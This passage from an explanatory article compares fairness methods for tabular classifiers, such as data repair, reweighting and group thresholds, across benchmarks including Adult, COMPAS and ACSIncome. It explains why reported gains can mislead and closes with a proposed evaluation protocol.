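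The methods that intervene after training, reject option and equalized odds, reduced the gaps most for a given loss of accuracy. Reject option changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Equalized odds changes some predictions at random, with probabilities that depend on the group. Angelozzi and Arcolezi think these methods worked best because they work on a model's predictions and do not have to learn a correction from noisy data.

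To compare the stages, they combined accuracy (or a similar measure, F1) and the gap between groups into one score, the distance from a perfect result:

score = √[½(1 − accuracy)² + ½(gap)²]

Methods that act after training had lower (better) scores than methods that act before it in 73% of comparisons, by 0.020 on average. At 80% accuracy, that is roughly the benefit of reducing the gap from 0.15 to 0.10. Their advantage over methods that act during training was 0.029. The reported p-values are below 10⁻¹⁶, but they come from about 11,000 comparisons on the same four datasets, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on other datasets.

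The remover's results mostly overlapped with those of classifiers trained on the private data without any fairness method, and were sometimes slightly worse. Angelozzi and Arcolezi blame this on their uniform data preparation, which did not meet the remover's requirements. LFR often brought the gaps close to 0 but greatly reduced accuracy, and on COMPAS it sometimes left only one outcome in the training data. Reweighting was the most stable of the three methods that act before training.

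The adjustments after training used real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover. When the researchers repeated the experiment using records covered by the guarantee for this step, the same two methods still performed best. But both need each applicant's S when a decision is made. Where using S at that point is not allowed, the practical choices in this benchmark are reweighting and exponentiated gradient, which imposes a fairness constraint during training. Exponentiated gradient preserved accuracy better than reweighting but reduced the gaps less.

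### Why thresholds on a strong model are hard to beat

Suppose a lender knows each person's true probability of repaying, given their features and group, and has decided how many people to approve in each group. Approving someone is more likely to be correct the higher their probability is, so the lender makes the most accurate decisions by setting a cut-off for each group and approving the people above it. Repairing the data cannot make these decisions more accurate at the same approval rates.

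In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but a good model may estimate them closely. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether such estimates are close enough. They used equalized odds instead of parity. Earlier theory gives a similar result for equalized odds. If a model's scores have nearly the lowest possible squared error, group thresholds on those scores are nearly optimal too.

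They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to thresholds in two ways. Researchers usually set thresholds to make the groups' error rates exactly equal, while rival methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. The rival methods also often started from a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt dealt with both problems as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models on each dataset, with and without fairness methods.
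2. For every model, find the group thresholds that maximise accuracy and ignore fairness. They call this "unprocessing", because it undoes the effect of a fairness method on the final decisions.
3. Pick the model that is now the most accurate on validation data.
4. Set new group thresholds on this model's scores for each permitted gap in error rates, in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

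The comparison covered 11,000 models trained on six datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. Setting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Methods that change the data did poorly, and LFR in particular produced no model near the best trade-offs on the census data.

On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after step 2 was built with a fairness method. On two of these, the method was the correlation remover, which removes the linear relationship between S and the features. Changing the data may therefore sometimes help a model make better predictions, even if thresholds are the better way to make its decisions fair. Cruz and Hardt did not test the disparate impact remover.

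Allowing a gap between error rates can also make thresholds less arbitrary. Making the rates exactly equal may require random decisions for some people. In an example in the paper, allowing a gap of 0.05 made random decisions unnecessary.

This is a strong argument against the remover when a decision-maker can use S, because the remover also needs S and does not choose its changes to preserve accuracy. The argument is weaker in other situations. An American employer may not use separate test cut-offs by race or sex, however accurate they are, and a lender might not know its applicants' race. In those cases, the relevant comparison is between methods that need S only in training, such as reweighting and the generators. Thresholds also don't help an organisation that publishes data and cannot control which models other people train on it.

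The evidence is limited to tabular data, and the smallest dataset had 49,000 records, so it may not apply to a dataset as small as German credit, which has 1,000. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests group thresholds because they work with any classifier already in use, but the thresholds did harm in some of its eight evaluations.

### Why reported gains may not last

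FairGAN's average risk difference of 0.046 is very imprecise because it comes from only five generated datasets. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.10, which includes the 0.090 and 0.097 that later studies found. With 20 datasets that varied as much, the interval would have extended about 0.02 on either side of the average.

Small groups make the problem worse. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) split COMPAS at random 20 times and checked whether the gap for combinations of protected attributes exceeded a fixed limit. For one small group, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half of the splits. The paper's test, which accounts for group size, gave the same result every time.

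The make-up of the test set can also make a method look fairer than it is. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) examined eight ways of using large language models for fairer predictions on Adult. The methods looked promising on test sets in which the sexes or races had equal shares of high earners, but their average risk difference was 138% higher on randomly chosen test records. This is partly because even a perfect classifier has a risk difference of 0.20 on a random test set, compared with 0 on a balanced one, since a larger share of men than women are high earners in the real data.

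Some measures only reflect how a method works. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) compares the remover with reweighting, LFR and another pre-processing method on three datasets, and reports the disparate impact ratio of the processed data. On one dataset, which must be Adult, one processed version keeps the original ratio of 0.360 and another has a ratio of exactly 1. The first is evidently the remover's, and the second matches what reweighting guarantees. These ratios don't show how a classifier would treat people.

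Improving parity can make groups' error rates less equal. In Chen and colleagues' study of 17 methods, LFR had the best average rank for the risk difference but one of the worst for the gap in error rates. On average, the fairness methods in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark reduced the risk difference by 0.088 compared with using private data alone, but widened the gap between the groups' accuracies by 0.020.

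Measured accuracy and error rates depend on the recorded outcomes being right. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) trained three kinds of classifier on 14 datasets and calculated how far off fairness measures could be if the data contained measurement bias. Even a small amount of bias could make a measured result meaningless. Statistical parity was more robust than measures that use the recorded outcome, which is a practical reason to use it when the labels are in doubt.

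### The trouble with Adult

Almost every comparison so far uses Adult, including the one that favours TabFairGDT. *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Ding, Hardt and colleagues, argues for replacing it. A central objection is that the dataset's $50,000 cut-off was a high income in 1994. Only 11% of the women in the data earned more, so a classifier learns mainly to recognise an unusual minority of women, and conclusions about fairness may depend on the cut-off.

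A rough calculation shows how much the choice of cut-off can matter. Suppose women's and men's incomes, on a suitable scale, follow bell curves of equal width. The shares earning above $50,000 then imply that their means are 0.72 standard deviations apart. The table shows what other cut-offs would give for the same two curves.

| Men above the cut-off | Women above the cut-off | Disparate impact ratio | Risk difference |
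|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 31% (the actual $50,000) | 11% | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Raising the cut-off makes data with the same incomes look less fair by the ratio but fairer by the risk difference. A high cut-off therefore makes it much easier to bring the risk difference below 0.05.

Papers also use different versions of the Adult dataset. Friedler and colleagues used 30,162 records, Chen and colleagues used 45,222, and Angelozzi and Arcolezi used 47,621 with only ten attributes. According to *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that act during training, small differences in data preparation and splits can significantly affect results.

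Ding and colleagues built new datasets from a more recent census survey. The income version, ACSIncome, has about 1.6 million records. Cruz and Hardt used these datasets but left out two other popular ones, COMPAS and German credit. They avoided COMPAS because of measurement bias and because its features leak information about the outcome. German credit is small, dates from 1973 to 1975, and records sex in a way that makes it impossible to recover. Yet Friedler and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used sex as a protected attribute on German credit, so their results for sex on that dataset are best ignored.

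### A short evaluation protocol

1. **Choose the baselines.** Train the same classifiers on the original data without the S column and on reweighted data. If decisions may use S, add group thresholds on the most accurate model available. Include the crude method of overwriting random predictions, to check that the gain in fairness is more than a loss of accuracy would buy.
2. **Treat the methods equally.** Give each one the same columns and the same number of attempts at tuning, and compare their accuracy at the same level of fairness.
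3. **Use several datasets.** At least one should be large and recent, such as ACSIncome. If the outcome depends on a cut-off, try more than one.
4. **Repeat the split at least 20 times.** Learn the repair or train the generator on the training part alone, and start again for each split. Test on real people in their natural proportions.
5. **State what happens to the test records.** For the remover, report results with and without repairing them, and apply the repair stored from the training data instead of computing a new one.
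6. **Measure more than parity.** Report each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate along with overall accuracy. Anyone can then calculate the ratio and the risk difference. If other people will receive the data, also report the lowest balanced error that several models achieve in predicting S.
7. **Publish every run.** Include the ones that failed, with the code, the random seeds, the tuning ranges, and the number of records and columns left after preparation. Say whether the method needs S in training only or for every decision.
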